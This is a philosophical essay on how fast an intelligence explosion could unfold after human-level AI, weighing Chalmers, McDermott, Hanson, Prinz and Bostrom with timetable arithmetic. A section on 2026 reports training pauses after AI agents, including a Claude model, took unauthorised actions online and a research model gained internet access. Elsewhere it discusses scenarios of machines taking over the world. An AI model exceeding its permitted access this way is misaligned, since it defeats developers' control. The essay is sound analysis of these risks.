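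A limited supply of training data could make each generation of AI take longer to develop. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that developers now improve their data by drawing on human work, for example by paying experts for demonstrations. Above the human level there is no such work, so AI systems will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it. If so, it counts against a rapid takeoff but not against eventual superintelligence.

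The same difficulty can appear as small gains or as long generations, depending on when designers call a system the next generation. If a laboratory's machines improve by 2 percent a year, it can count a new generation every year with a 2 percent gain, or every five years with a 10 percent gain. Chalmers counts a system as AIₙ₊₁ only if it is ahead of its maker by at least δ. A slowdown therefore makes generations longer, unless the improvements never add up to δ, in which case there is no next generation.

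### McDermott's objection

Drew McDermott, the AI researcher whose doubts about extendible methods came up under premise 2, raised the problem of shrinking gains in the journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), he called the argument unsound because, as Chalmers quotes him, a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". His mathematics is right, and the series that levels off at 1.21 is an example.

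Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, under which each AIₙ₊₁ exceeds AIₙ by at least a fixed positive amount, δ. Increases that shrink towards zero would eventually fall below δ, so they can't all belong to the series the induction describes.

This defends the validity of the argument but gives no reason to think that the series exists. Defining AI₁₂ doesn't ensure that AI₁₁ can build it. If the actual gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the machine after AI₁ is not significantly more intelligent than its maker, so there is no AI₂ and the second line of the induction is false. McDermott's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that line. Chalmers accepts that the line can be questioned, and says only that the formal point about limits gives no reason to do so.

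Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", the range of possible minds and the routes between them. He had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, but he would be surprised if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation allows. That is a reason to believe that intelligence greater than ours is possible, but it is little evidence about the size of the steps and none about how long each one takes.

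Chalmers thinks premise 3 also survives McDermott's point that no method can be extended without limit. He doubts that any single method would lead all the way from AI to AI++, and expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new ones. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend more on the search for new methods, which could take up most of the time between AI and AI++.

The journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article because of a miscommunication with the editors, and he put a corrected version on his Yale website. In it he also argued that there is no extendible method if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but can't find one quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that his definition was too demanding, because it requires each improved program to solve every problem in a very hard class efficiently.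 They said that for an intelligence explosion, a program need only improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. McDermott accepted the rebuttal. Even if he had rejected it, an objection about how fast problems get harder would seem to threaten the timetable for AI++ more directly than its existence, because a slow search may still succeed.

### What faster hardware can speed up

On the question of time, Chalmers says that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats new insights in AI research as serial work, in which each idea depends on earlier ones. Adding more copies of a researcher then doesn't help, but thinking faster does. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of such work in a few days. The takeoff would then be fast in calendar time, though still slow relative to the system's speed of thought.

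Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's series applies here too, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments or factories. Let *f* be the share of each two-year cycle that can't be sped up, and let *s* be the factor by which the rest speeds up. The 49 generations then take

98 × (f + (1 − f)/s) years

| Share that cannot speed up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time at all |
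|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 years | 1 year | No time |
| A hundredth | 10.7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| A tenth | 18.6 years | 10.7 years | 9.8 years |
| Half | 53.9 years | 49.5 years | 49 years |

If a tenth of each cycle can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total from 98 years to 9.8. If half can't, the total is at least 49 years. The total can fall below five years only if the fixed share is no more than about a twentieth.

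The speed explosion runs into the same obstacle. Suppose the first cycle consists of 1.8 years of thinking and 0.2 years of waiting, and that the thinking time halves with each new generation while the waiting time stays the same. Over all 49 generations, thinking takes 3.6 years and waiting takes 9.8, for a total of 13.4 years instead of four. From the fifth generation onward, the machines spend most of their time waiting.

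A defender of the fast timetable can reply that the wait won't stay fixed, because more intelligent designers may need fewer experiments, simulate them, or run many at once. That is reasonable, and it could shorten the totals a good deal, but it is a further claim about what intelligence can do, and fast hardware doesn't guarantee it.

The size of the fixed share depends on what the machines have to improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, mainly the time needed to train new models, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories. These delays complicate Chalmers's premise. A single speed advantage over the human brain shortens every generation by the same factor, so generation times keep falling only if the machines keep getting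 faster. If they get faster through new chips, each round includes one of the slowest parts of the process. They avoid much of that delay if better software lets existing chips do the same work in less time.

Training each new generation of models can also delay software progress. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates this delay for a period of accelerating software progress after AI has fully automated AI research. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes the period about twice as long if the initial training run takes 30 days, and about three times as long if it takes 100. Unless the inputs are very extreme, the period then lasts more than seven months with the 30-day run and more than ten with the 100-day run. Forethought has limited confidence in the method, and the model assumes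 full automation from the start. Still, a takeoff can be fast even if retraining triples its length. To rule out a takeoff within years, an argument from bottlenecks needs a bottleneck much longer than a 100-day training run, or a reason why AI++ requires a great many such runs.

### A Manhattan Project every second

In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers suggests that even if machines are close to the limits of what better algorithms can achieve, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that does in one second what took the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses five years. The gap between this being and us would be at least as wide as between a human and a dog, he says, though it might not be as wide as between a human and a mouse. It would be wider still with hundreds of AI+ systems in place of the geniuses.

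This would preserve much of the conclusion's practical importance even if the proportionality thesis failed. Machines that got stuck at 1.21 times their starting intelligence could still transform the world by working extremely fast. They would not strictly be AI++, since Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. But that distinction might not matter much to the people affected, and in the reply he grants that it isn't easy to draw.

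The fallback needs its own timetable. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so to do five years' work in one second, a team of the same size would have to work 158 million times as fast, which takes 28 doublings of speed. At two years per doubling, that is 56 years. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, it is just under four years. A larger team could reduce the speed required, but only for work that the machines can divide among themselves. If *The Novelty Bottleneck* is right, they can't divide the work of producing new ideas.

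The Manhattan Project also built reactors and enrichment plants and tested a bomb. A team thinking 158 million times as fast as people could finish the calculations in a second but would then have to wait for the construction. Each day of waiting would be like 430,000 years to the team.

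## What "absent defeaters" excludes, from 2009 to the pauses of 2026

The timetables so far assume that people and machines keep building better machines whenever they can. A war could stop them, or they could decide that they have gone far enough. Chalmers excludes such cases with the words "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

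Chalmers bases this definition on the principle, given in a footnote, that someone who is able to do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So if someone is able to do something but doesn't, they must lack either enough motivation or favourable circumstances. He therefore calls the obstacles *motivational* and *situational* defeaters.

Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers can't rule out that a global war or an accident with nanotechnology will end technological progress before AI or AI+ exists, or that artificial systems will themselves cause such a disaster. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where those who could build the next system don't want to, and active prevention, where somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also be disinclined to build a successor,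 either because people designed it not to want one or because it works out that a successor would be against its interests.

Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that would stop a singularity, because that would reduce his conclusion to the nearly trivial claim that AI++ will exist unless something prevents it. Under his narrower definition, the argument can fail without a defeater. Suppose human-level machines exist, the world is at peace, money and electricity are plentiful, and thousands of willing researchers spend a century trying to build AI+ without success. No defeater has occurred, so premise 2 is false. If each generation's gains shrink until progress levels off, as McDermott suggested, premise 3 is false too. Chalmers calls these failures structural obstacles, and he distinguishes both them and correlation obstacles from defeaters. In a correlation obstacle, a self-improving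 ability such as programming grows enormously, but the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems or making peace, don't grow with it.

The argument is therefore about what people and machines will be *able* to build. Chalmers treats it as true by definition that they will build it if no defeater occurs. He doesn't think facts about AI can rule out a war or a ban, though people can argue on other grounds about how likely either is.

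### Why he expects trouble from motivation

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. He doesn't argue for this ranking directly. It seems to rest on the fact that motivation could fail at several points: the public could turn against AI as it gets closer, governments could forbid it, or the first AI+ systems could refuse to go further and stop others from doing so. He can't exclude disasters but gives no particular reason to expect one, and he thinks resources will probably hold out.

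Chalmers also gives reasons why a lack of motivation might not last. A single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems could be enough to restart the series. He says that a singularity may well be inevitable if this is the first AI+, but that if others already exist, they may be able to hold it back. He doubts that people could keep up active prevention indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

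### Two complaints about the hedge

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk in New York in 2009. By his account, Chalmers answered a question about defeaters by saying that they were pretty much anything that humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci objected that without a classification and analysis of defeaters, the argument amounts to claiming that something is true unless something proves it false.

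That is a fair objection to the answer Pigliucci reports, but Chalmers largely meets it in the published paper. He supplies the missing classification there, and the century of failed research described above would refute him. The objection still has some force against his claim about timing. If a defender can count anything that slows the machines down as a defeater, the claim that AI++ will follow "soon after" AI+ means only that it will follow soon unless something delays it.

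In the journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) argued that the strength of the forecast depends on how likely it is that no defeater occurs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of no defeaters, and an 80 percent chance that the three premises hold if there are none. The argument then gives AI++ a 40 percent chance of arriving on time, half of what the premises alone suggest.

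Prinz thought defeaters were likely. Chalmers reports that Prinz borrowed Bostrom's argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation, because simulated beings would greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Prinz added that the simulators would probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that the simulators would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved, and that these simulations would pose little danger to them. Prinz also mentioned ordinary defeaters, such as disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

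So Prinz is right that the argument alone doesn't give the probability of AI++, and Chalmers accepts this. But the 40 percent in the example is a minimum, because a defeater may be temporary. If AI++ still arrives on time in two fifths of the cases where a defeater occurs, the total rises to 60 percent. How often that happens depends on the deadline, since a thirty-year ban leaves plenty of time to recover if the deadline is centuries away, but none if it is five years away.

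A long takeoff also gives defeaters more time to occur. If a defeater has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, a one-year takeoff has a 99 percent chance of finishing without one, while a 110-year takeoff has a 33 percent chance.

Prinz read Chalmers's timetable as slower than it is. He concluded that no one then alive would see AI++ unless people found ways to live much longer. But the timetable sets only upper limits, so Chalmers's argument is consistent with a child born in 2010 living to see AI++.

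### Stopping and delaying

Chalmers defines defeaters in terms of prevention, but most obstacles to a technology only slow it down. His first example, nuclear war, may also only cause a delay, since he says it might "set back" our technological capacity enormously. Survivors could rebuild the universities and chip factories and reach AI++ two hundred years later.

The definition leaves open how long prevention has to last. Suppose AI exists in 2040, governments then ban further work for 150 years, and AI+ appears five years after the ban ends. If a temporary ban counts as a defeater, the case doesn't contradict premise 2, which applies only when there are no defeaters. If only permanent prevention counts, premise 2 is false, because AI+ took 155 years with no defeater.

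Both readings cause problems. If every temporary stop is a defeater, then a power cut at a laboratory is one, and the premises will never apply to the real world, because some work is always being interrupted. If only a permanent stop is a defeater, then a long but temporary ban doesn't count as one, so it can refute a premise that was meant to be about what people and machines are able to do.

It makes more sense to count an obstacle as a defeater only if it delays a step past its deadline. A ten-year moratorium is then not a defeater for premise 2, because AI+ can still follow AI within decades. It would be one if the premise required AI+ within five years. So although "AI++ within five years of AI, absent defeaters" seems a much bolder prediction than Chalmers's, many more events could delay AI++ past the deadline without making the prediction false.

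### Which side resource limits fall on

Chalmers concedes in the same footnote that the line is blurry between circumstances that keep a system from using a capacity and circumstances that mean it never had the capacity. He says resource limits could fall on either side, and that this won't matter much for his purposes. In his later reply he lists resource limits among the situational defeaters.

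Limited supplies matter a great deal for the speed of takeoff. Suppose each AI+ can design its successor in six months but then has to wait four years for new factories and power stations. The 49 generations would take about 220 years, compared with about 25 if supplies were unlimited.

If the shortage is a defeater, premise 3 holds, because it covers only a world without the shortage, where AI++ arrives within decades. But anyone who used the premise to predict the date would be wrong by almost two centuries. If the shortage is a lack of capacity rather than a defeater, the premise applies to the actual world, where the machines can't produce successors any faster, and the delay makes it false. AI++ eventually exists on both readings, so the eventual claim is true.

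The phrase "reasonably favourable circumstances" suggests which obstacles count as defeaters. On this view, a wartime embargo on chips counts as one, but the usual wait for a factory does not. Engineers have always worked with limited budgets and slow suppliers, so ordinary scarcity helps determine what they can build. This reading seems fairer if premise 3 is used as a prediction, but it means that the delays that stretch 49 generations beyond a few years count against the premise.

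Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" because resources such as energy are limited, and that the same could happen here. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and AI+ systems to find further ways of exploiting energy. He says something similar about money. This reasonably answers the worry that the series will stop, but it addresses how much energy there is, not how quickly it can be supplied. Even with enough energy for many generations, each new power station could take years to build.

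In the symposium, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised an unusual resource limit. According to Chalmers, Heylighen suggested that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, because values require a rich environment. Chalmers replied that an AI can live in a rich environment. He could have said that resource limits are defeaters, which the argument already sets aside. By answering the objection directly, he treated at least this limit as a question about what AI systems can do.

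### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their own training after AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. On 18 August OpenAI said that it was slowing much of its model development while it secured its systems, and that it had paused training of its next generation of models (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*). It was training its most capable models again by September, when it paused a second time after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

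OpenAI had the staff and machines to continue and chose not to, so its reasons were motivational in Chalmers's sense. But neither pause was a defeater. Eleven days is 0.3 percent of a decade, and the company used the time to strengthen its defences so that it could continue. Other developers were free to keep working, and one company's decision to stop prevents a more intelligent system from appearing only if nobody else can build it.

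The September pause was at most a delay, and it may not have lengthened the takeoff. If no system in 2026 was yet AI in Chalmers's sense, the pause could only have postponed the takeoff's start.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. Dey reported that the company stopped some higher-risk training exercises for several weeks and that most, but not all, had resumed by 31 August. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Because the pause covered only some exercises, it may not have delayed Anthropic's next model, let alone been a defeater.

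Later in the year, Anthropic did delay the first stage of training for its next frontier system by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. He had already called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

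A single six-week delay makes almost no difference to a takeoff that lasts four years or a century, but a delay that recurs in every generation can make a large difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced a small recurring delay. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

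The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to twelve weeks. Over the 49 generations of Chalmers's induction, the waits add up to more:

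| Wait in every generation | Added over 49 generations | A 4-year takeoff becomes | A 98-year takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.5 years | 5.5 years | 99.5 years |
| 14 days | 1.9 years | 5.9 years | 99.9 years |
| Six weeks | 5.6 years | 9.6 years | 103.6 years |
| One year | 49 years | 53 years | 147 years |

These figures probably overstate the effect of Anthropic's rule, because the previous model can keep doing research during the 14 days and the rule binds only one company. But a short delay matters much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, since two weeks per generation lengthens a four-year takeoff by nearly half and a 98-year takeoff by 2 percent. AI++ still arrives in all of these cases.

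A law could come closer to a defeater. Amodei has proposed limits on recursive self-improvement and a power for regulators to block the training of new models when they judge the risk unacceptable. A government that used such powers to stop every developer for long enough would be doing what Chalmers calls active prevention. But Amodei is not asking for that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The cadets and staff at West Point had given Chalmers much the same reason.

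Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. But if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race to superintelligence, he would want developers to resume, as slowly as they can without losing to China. Even in his plan, the length of the pause depends on what a rival does, which is some evidence for Chalmers's doubt that prevention could succeed indefinitely. It is still compatible with a delay of years.

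### Chips and electricity

A developer can't end a shortage of memory chips or electric power by changing its mind, as it can with these pauses. A company might have the money, the staff and a finished design for a larger model, and still have to wait for a supplier to expand a factory or for a utility to connect a data centre. If it can get the same improvement from a smaller training run, the shortage may not delay it. Otherwise the shortage does delay it, but counts as a defeater only if it lasts past the deadline in question.

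Such a wait could also recur. If each generation of models needs more chips and power than the last, developers may face a new shortage every time, and the waits may grow longer. A one-year wait in every generation would stretch the four-year takeoff in the table to 53 years. Someone who calls the shortage a defeater could still say that the machines were capable of a four-year takeoff, even though AI++ would take half a century to arrive.

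## 2012: Robin Hanson accepts the conclusion and calls it too weak

By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 articles in the journal symposium on his paper were wholeheartedly skeptical. The economist Robin Hanson's article, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), was not among them. Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but thought it claimed too little. He agreed that civilisation should have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but he thought anyone could predict this by extending historical trends, without any premises about machines that design better machines. Chalmers reported this as the charge that his conclusion was too weak to be significant.

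If ordinary growth would produce AI++ within centuries anyway, Chalmers's conclusion shows nothing about how long a takeoff would last.

### Three eras of growth

Hanson argues that humanity's capacities have grown throughout its history, and at an increasing rate. The number of foragers grew from ten thousand to ten million over roughly a million years, doubling about every hundred thousand years. Between about five thousand and three hundred years ago, the number of farmers doubled about every thousand years. Over the last century of industry, the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years.

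Farming populations grew about 100 times as fast as foraging ones, and the industrial economy has grown about 67 times as fast as farming did. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between 1.8 and 2.7 months, which Hanson describes as "every few months or less". He expects the new era, if there is one, to start within a century or so, because industry seems to have already had more doublings than foraging or farming had. His figures support this only loosely, because a century of doubling every fifteen years gives about seven doublings, which is more than farming's five but fewer than foraging's ten. He therefore also needs to count the growth of the earlier industrial centuries.

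Hanson has another reason, besides the pattern, to expect a faster era. In *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he summarises a 1998 article in which he argued that the supply of investment capital gives the world economy two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things sooner limits rates of return. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested to him that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about another century and a half.

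Anyone who extrapolates from past eras has to decide that those eras are the right cases to compare. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One critic had grouped the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, in his view, had ever come true. Hanson compared it with other cases and predicted something very different.

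Hanson includes mental capacities in the general growth. For many mental tasks, he says, our civilisation is already as far beyond the people of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. The intelligence of individuals working without outside help, which may be what Chalmers meant, has been rising too. Average IQ scores in rich countries have risen by three points a decade for about a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If growth speeds up again, Hanson thinks, centuries of similar gains could put our descendants as far above us as we are above mice. He concludes that we can expect superintelligence by assuming only that long-term trends continue, though he allows that trends can stop and that some capacities may have limits.

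### Ninety points in three hundred years

Chalmers replied that Hanson "ignores the crucial temporal element in the conclusion". At three points a decade, people would gain 90 IQ points in 300 years. He says this would take them to the level of AI+ at best, not AI++.

The arithmetic supports him. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 90 points is six standard deviations. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion scores that far above average. After three centuries, the average person would be roughly as intelligent as the few most intelligent people alive today. The tests mean little so far from the average, but nothing suggests that such a gain would be as large as the difference between a human and a mouse.

 

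Hanson suggested, though, that IQ gains would be enough if growth sped up again. If the economy's doubling time fell from fifteen years to three months, growth would be sixty times as fast, and if IQ gains sped up as much, they would deliver the 90 points in five years. But Hanson gives no reason why IQ gains should speed up as much as the economy. The Flynn effect covers only about one century of one era, so it includes no earlier jump to extrapolate from.

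### Has the speed-up already happened?

Economic growth is the stronger part of Hanson's case. Chalmers concedes that economic and cultural development may be more powerful than the Flynn effect, but he sees little reason to think it can raise a community's intelligence within centuries by as much as the gap between mouse and human. Hanson says the last such increase took 100,000 years. Growth would have to be hundreds of times faster to produce another in a few centuries, and Chalmers says that Hanson "gives no argument for this enormous speed-up".

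Hanson argues for a third jump by pointing out that growth has jumped by a similar factor twice before. Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, but by his figures his conclusion hardly depends on one, because most of the speed-up came with industry. Human capacity doubled about once in the 95,000 years before farming and nearly five times under farming. The last century added about seven doublings, and the two centuries before it added at most thirteen more, even if the economy was already growing at today's rate. The whole increase since 100,000 years ago is therefore between 12 and 26 doublings. At the present rate of one doubling every fifteen years, the same increase would take about 185 to 385 years.

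So Chalmers's point about time doesn't refute this part of the case. A better reply is that Hanson's figures measure population and economic output rather than intelligence. Ten million foragers were not a thousand times as intelligent as ten thousand, and an economy can double many times without containing any single system far more intelligent than a human.

Hanson anticipates this reply. He says that curing diseases and ending poverty depend on what civilisation as a whole can do, not on what an isolated individual can do. Chalmers also can't simply dismiss the help people get from their tools, because in 2010 he stipulated that "technologically extended minds" count as artificial, and as AI+ if they are intelligent enough. Hanson's measure is therefore reasonable for the benefits of superintelligence. It works less well for the dangers, because civilisation's total capacity includes everybody's,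 and a threat arises only if some part of civilisation becomes much more powerful than the rest.

Hanson's trend could also produce rapid growth. If his next era arrives and the economy doubles every three months, a hundredfold increase takes about 20 months. The trend he cites to show that superintelligence needs no special explanation could therefore include a century of familiar growth followed by a hundredfold increase within two years.

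### Old and young, humans and machines

The rest of Hanson's commentary is about conflict. Chalmers feared that more intelligent systems might treat us badly or not share our values. Hanson answers that older generations have always had both fears about younger ones. People have protected themselves from bad treatment partly by saving during their most productive years and relying on the law to protect their savings in old age. They could help preserve their values by leaving money on condition that their heirs keep certain loyalties, although courts today enforce few such conditions. He thinks that strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts would be easier and safer than pursuing Chalmers's ideal of AI systems with provably benign values. Our descendants would hesitate to break these contracts, he argues, because that could undermine the contract law they also depend on.

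Chalmers saw two problems, both caused by "the enormous differences in power between AI+ systems and humans". Humans may have too little to pay AI+ systems with, and the systems may have little incentive to respect human law. He thought encounters between indigenous and invading human societies tend to show that even fairly similar values might not be enough to solve these problems.

Hanson responded in *When Is "Soon"?*, a blog post that must postdate Chalmers's reply because it quotes it. He asks where the enormous difference in power comes from. Such a difference makes sense in what he calls a "foom" scenario, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated such scenarios in a long series of blog posts and live in 2011. Chalmers, however, had claimed only that great growth would come within centuries.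 Hanson says that people many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, and that their conflicts stayed manageable mainly because generations alive at the same time had roughly comparable power. He thinks Chalmers should either admit that he has foom in mind or explain why the same worries arise without it.

Chalmers's definition of AI+ partly supports Hanson, because an AI+ need only be slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An enormous difference in power would have to come from something else, such as the number of machines, their speed, or a quick move from AI+ to AI++.

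How large it is between people of neighbouring generations depends on how long the rise takes. Suppose that capability rises a hundredfold at a steady percentage rate over 300 years, and that generations are 25 years apart. There are then twelve generations, and each is

100^(1/12) ≈ 1.47

times as capable as the last, or about 47 percent more capable. If the hundredfold rise takes three years, somebody who starts work at 25 as it begins is 28 when it ends.

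| Time for a hundredfold rise | Increase in 25 years | Increase in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 180 years | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 years | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 40 years | 18 times | 100 times (the whole rise) |
| 3 years | 100 times (the whole rise) | 100 times (the whole rise) |

The top row supports Hanson. A gap of 47 percent between parents and children is large, but it looks like pensions and contracts could survive it. However, Chalmers's second and third premises allow at most 180 years, even on the loosest reading of "within decades". If each step takes twenty years, the rise takes forty, and people 25 years apart in age differ by a factor of 18. A gap that large doesn't require a machine to take over the world in a weekend. Hanson treats Chalmers's conclusion as his whole claim and leaves out the range between a weekend and three centuries.

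The table also assumes that each generation shares in the rise, so the less capable people are the old, who eventually die. Chalmers was worried about humans and machines, and if people go on having children of ordinary human ability while the machines improve, the gap between the two groups keeps widening. On the 300-year schedule, machines would be 4.6 times as capable as people after one century, ten times after a century and a half, and a hundred times at the end. A slow rise gives people more time to prepare or enhance themselves, but it doesn't keep the two groups close together.

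Hanson imagines that the industrial revolution never happened, so the economy still doubles only every thousand years, but that people can preserve brains in plastic and revive them much later. A tiny fraction of each generation is preserved and wakes at some point during the next thousand generations. Hanson doubts that this would make conflict unmanageable, or make it crucial for the present generation to control the values of every later one. With 25 years to a generation, the last sleepers would wake after 25,000 years, in an economy 33 million times as large. It seems this society would have little to fear from them. But the sleepers themselves might not be safe, since they would depend on the goodwill of far more powerful strangers. Chalmers fears that all of humanity could end up in that position.

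### Which clocks speed up

Hanson's picture of a gradual rise depends on generations getting shorter as change gets faster. He imagines as much change in the next 300 years as in the last 100,000, with the same kinds of events "just compressed closer in time". The last 100,000 years contained about 4,000 generations, and fitting that many into 300 years would require a new one every 27 days. Copied or emulated minds might manage this, but people who bear and raise children can't. If generations stayed at 25 years, each would live through as much change as more than 300 past generations did.

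In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a response to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Hanson accepts that if change speeds up while lifespans stay constant or lengthen, overlapping generations will differ more in capacity and values. In his commentary on Chalmers, he also lists faster growth as one of several things that might make future conflicts interestingly different from past ones. He denies that it matters much whether our descendants are machines or flesh. The person who posted the comment online objected that someone could also call a computer virus our descendant, and that this would be no reason to treat it like a child. That objection is about what the machines are like, so it would apply to a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

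Chalmers and Hanson could both accept that a large gap between groups living at the same time is dangerous, and that faster change tends to widen it. Their disagreement about speed is over whether human institutions would speed up too. Hanson advises defining "soon" by what else happens first. By that measure, if machines, courts and human lives all sped up by the same factor, a takeoff of three years would be no more disruptive than one of 300. But some of them probably won't. In answer to another contributor, Marcus Hutter, Chalmers says that the world is likely to contain "unaccelerated processes" with which to compare a speed explosion. Pregnancy, childhood and unaided human thought are obvious candidates, and the number of calendar years still matters for people who depend on them.

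A steady rise is also an assumption. If most of the rise came in one late jump, nearly the whole gap would be between people alive at the same time. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view of intelligence. Evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him.

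### How "rapid" entered the definition

Chalmers changed his definition of a singularity between the 2010 paper and the 2012 reply. In the paper, he described a loose sense, in which ever-faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He adopted a "core sense" between the two, in which machines design better machines in the series Good described, "whether or not" a speed explosion accompanies it. He began the reply by defining a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. A series that took 400 years to reach AI++ would fit the 2010 definition but hardly the 2012 one.

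Chalmers could have answered Hanson with the first definition, which distinguishes a singularity by its mechanism, but he didn't. At today's rate of growth, the world economy would double twenty times in 300 years and become about a million times larger. That could happen through more people, better schools and better tools, without any machine designing a more intelligent one. So Hanson's trends might make Chalmers's conclusion true without a singularity in the 2010 sense. The mechanism also affects who gains power, because a series of self-improving machines could leave people behind in a way that better schools would not.

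Including "rapid" in the definition lets Chalmers exclude slow growth more simply. But he then has to show that the increase will be rapid, and his induction from AI+ to AI++ includes no timescale. This strengthens Hanson's complaint that Chalmers speaks in general terms about growth within centuries but relies on something faster when critics press him.

The new wording may not mean that Chalmers changed his mind. In 2010 he had already written that the argument suggests "a rapid step from AI+ to AI++", and a rise over forty years would be rapid by any historical standard but would not resemble foom. He also didn't tighten the premises to match the new wording. When he restates the argument a few pages after the new definition, "soon after" still means roughly "within decades".

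## 2014 onward: takeoff speed as a separate question, and why it matters for strategy

Chalmers and Hanson argued about the length of the takeoff while arguing about other things. Nick Bostrom gave it its own chapter in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he again kept it separate from the question of when human-level AI arrives.

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult in a developed country with the usual access to information and technology. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. AI++ is a lower level, since Chalmers compares it with the most intelligent single human. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last because that determines what people can do in the meantime.

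| Bostrom's category | Length | What people can do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, try one policy after another, negotiate treaties, build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing they haven't planned in advance |

If AI+ comes twenty years after AI, and AI++ twenty years after that, each step is "within decades" and Chalmers's premises are true. The takeoff lasts forty years, which Bostrom would call slow. The premises would also be true if the whole takeoff lasted ten days.

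The fast-takeoff claim here covers anything up to a few years, so it includes Bostrom's moderate category as well as his fast one. Yudkowsky's four-year series, for example, would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. A reader who finds it absurd that machines could overtake humanity in an afternoon has rejected Bostrom's fast takeoff, but has no reason yet to reject a takeoff that lasts two years.

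### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort, weighted by quality, that the developers, the rest of the world, and the system itself put into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms.

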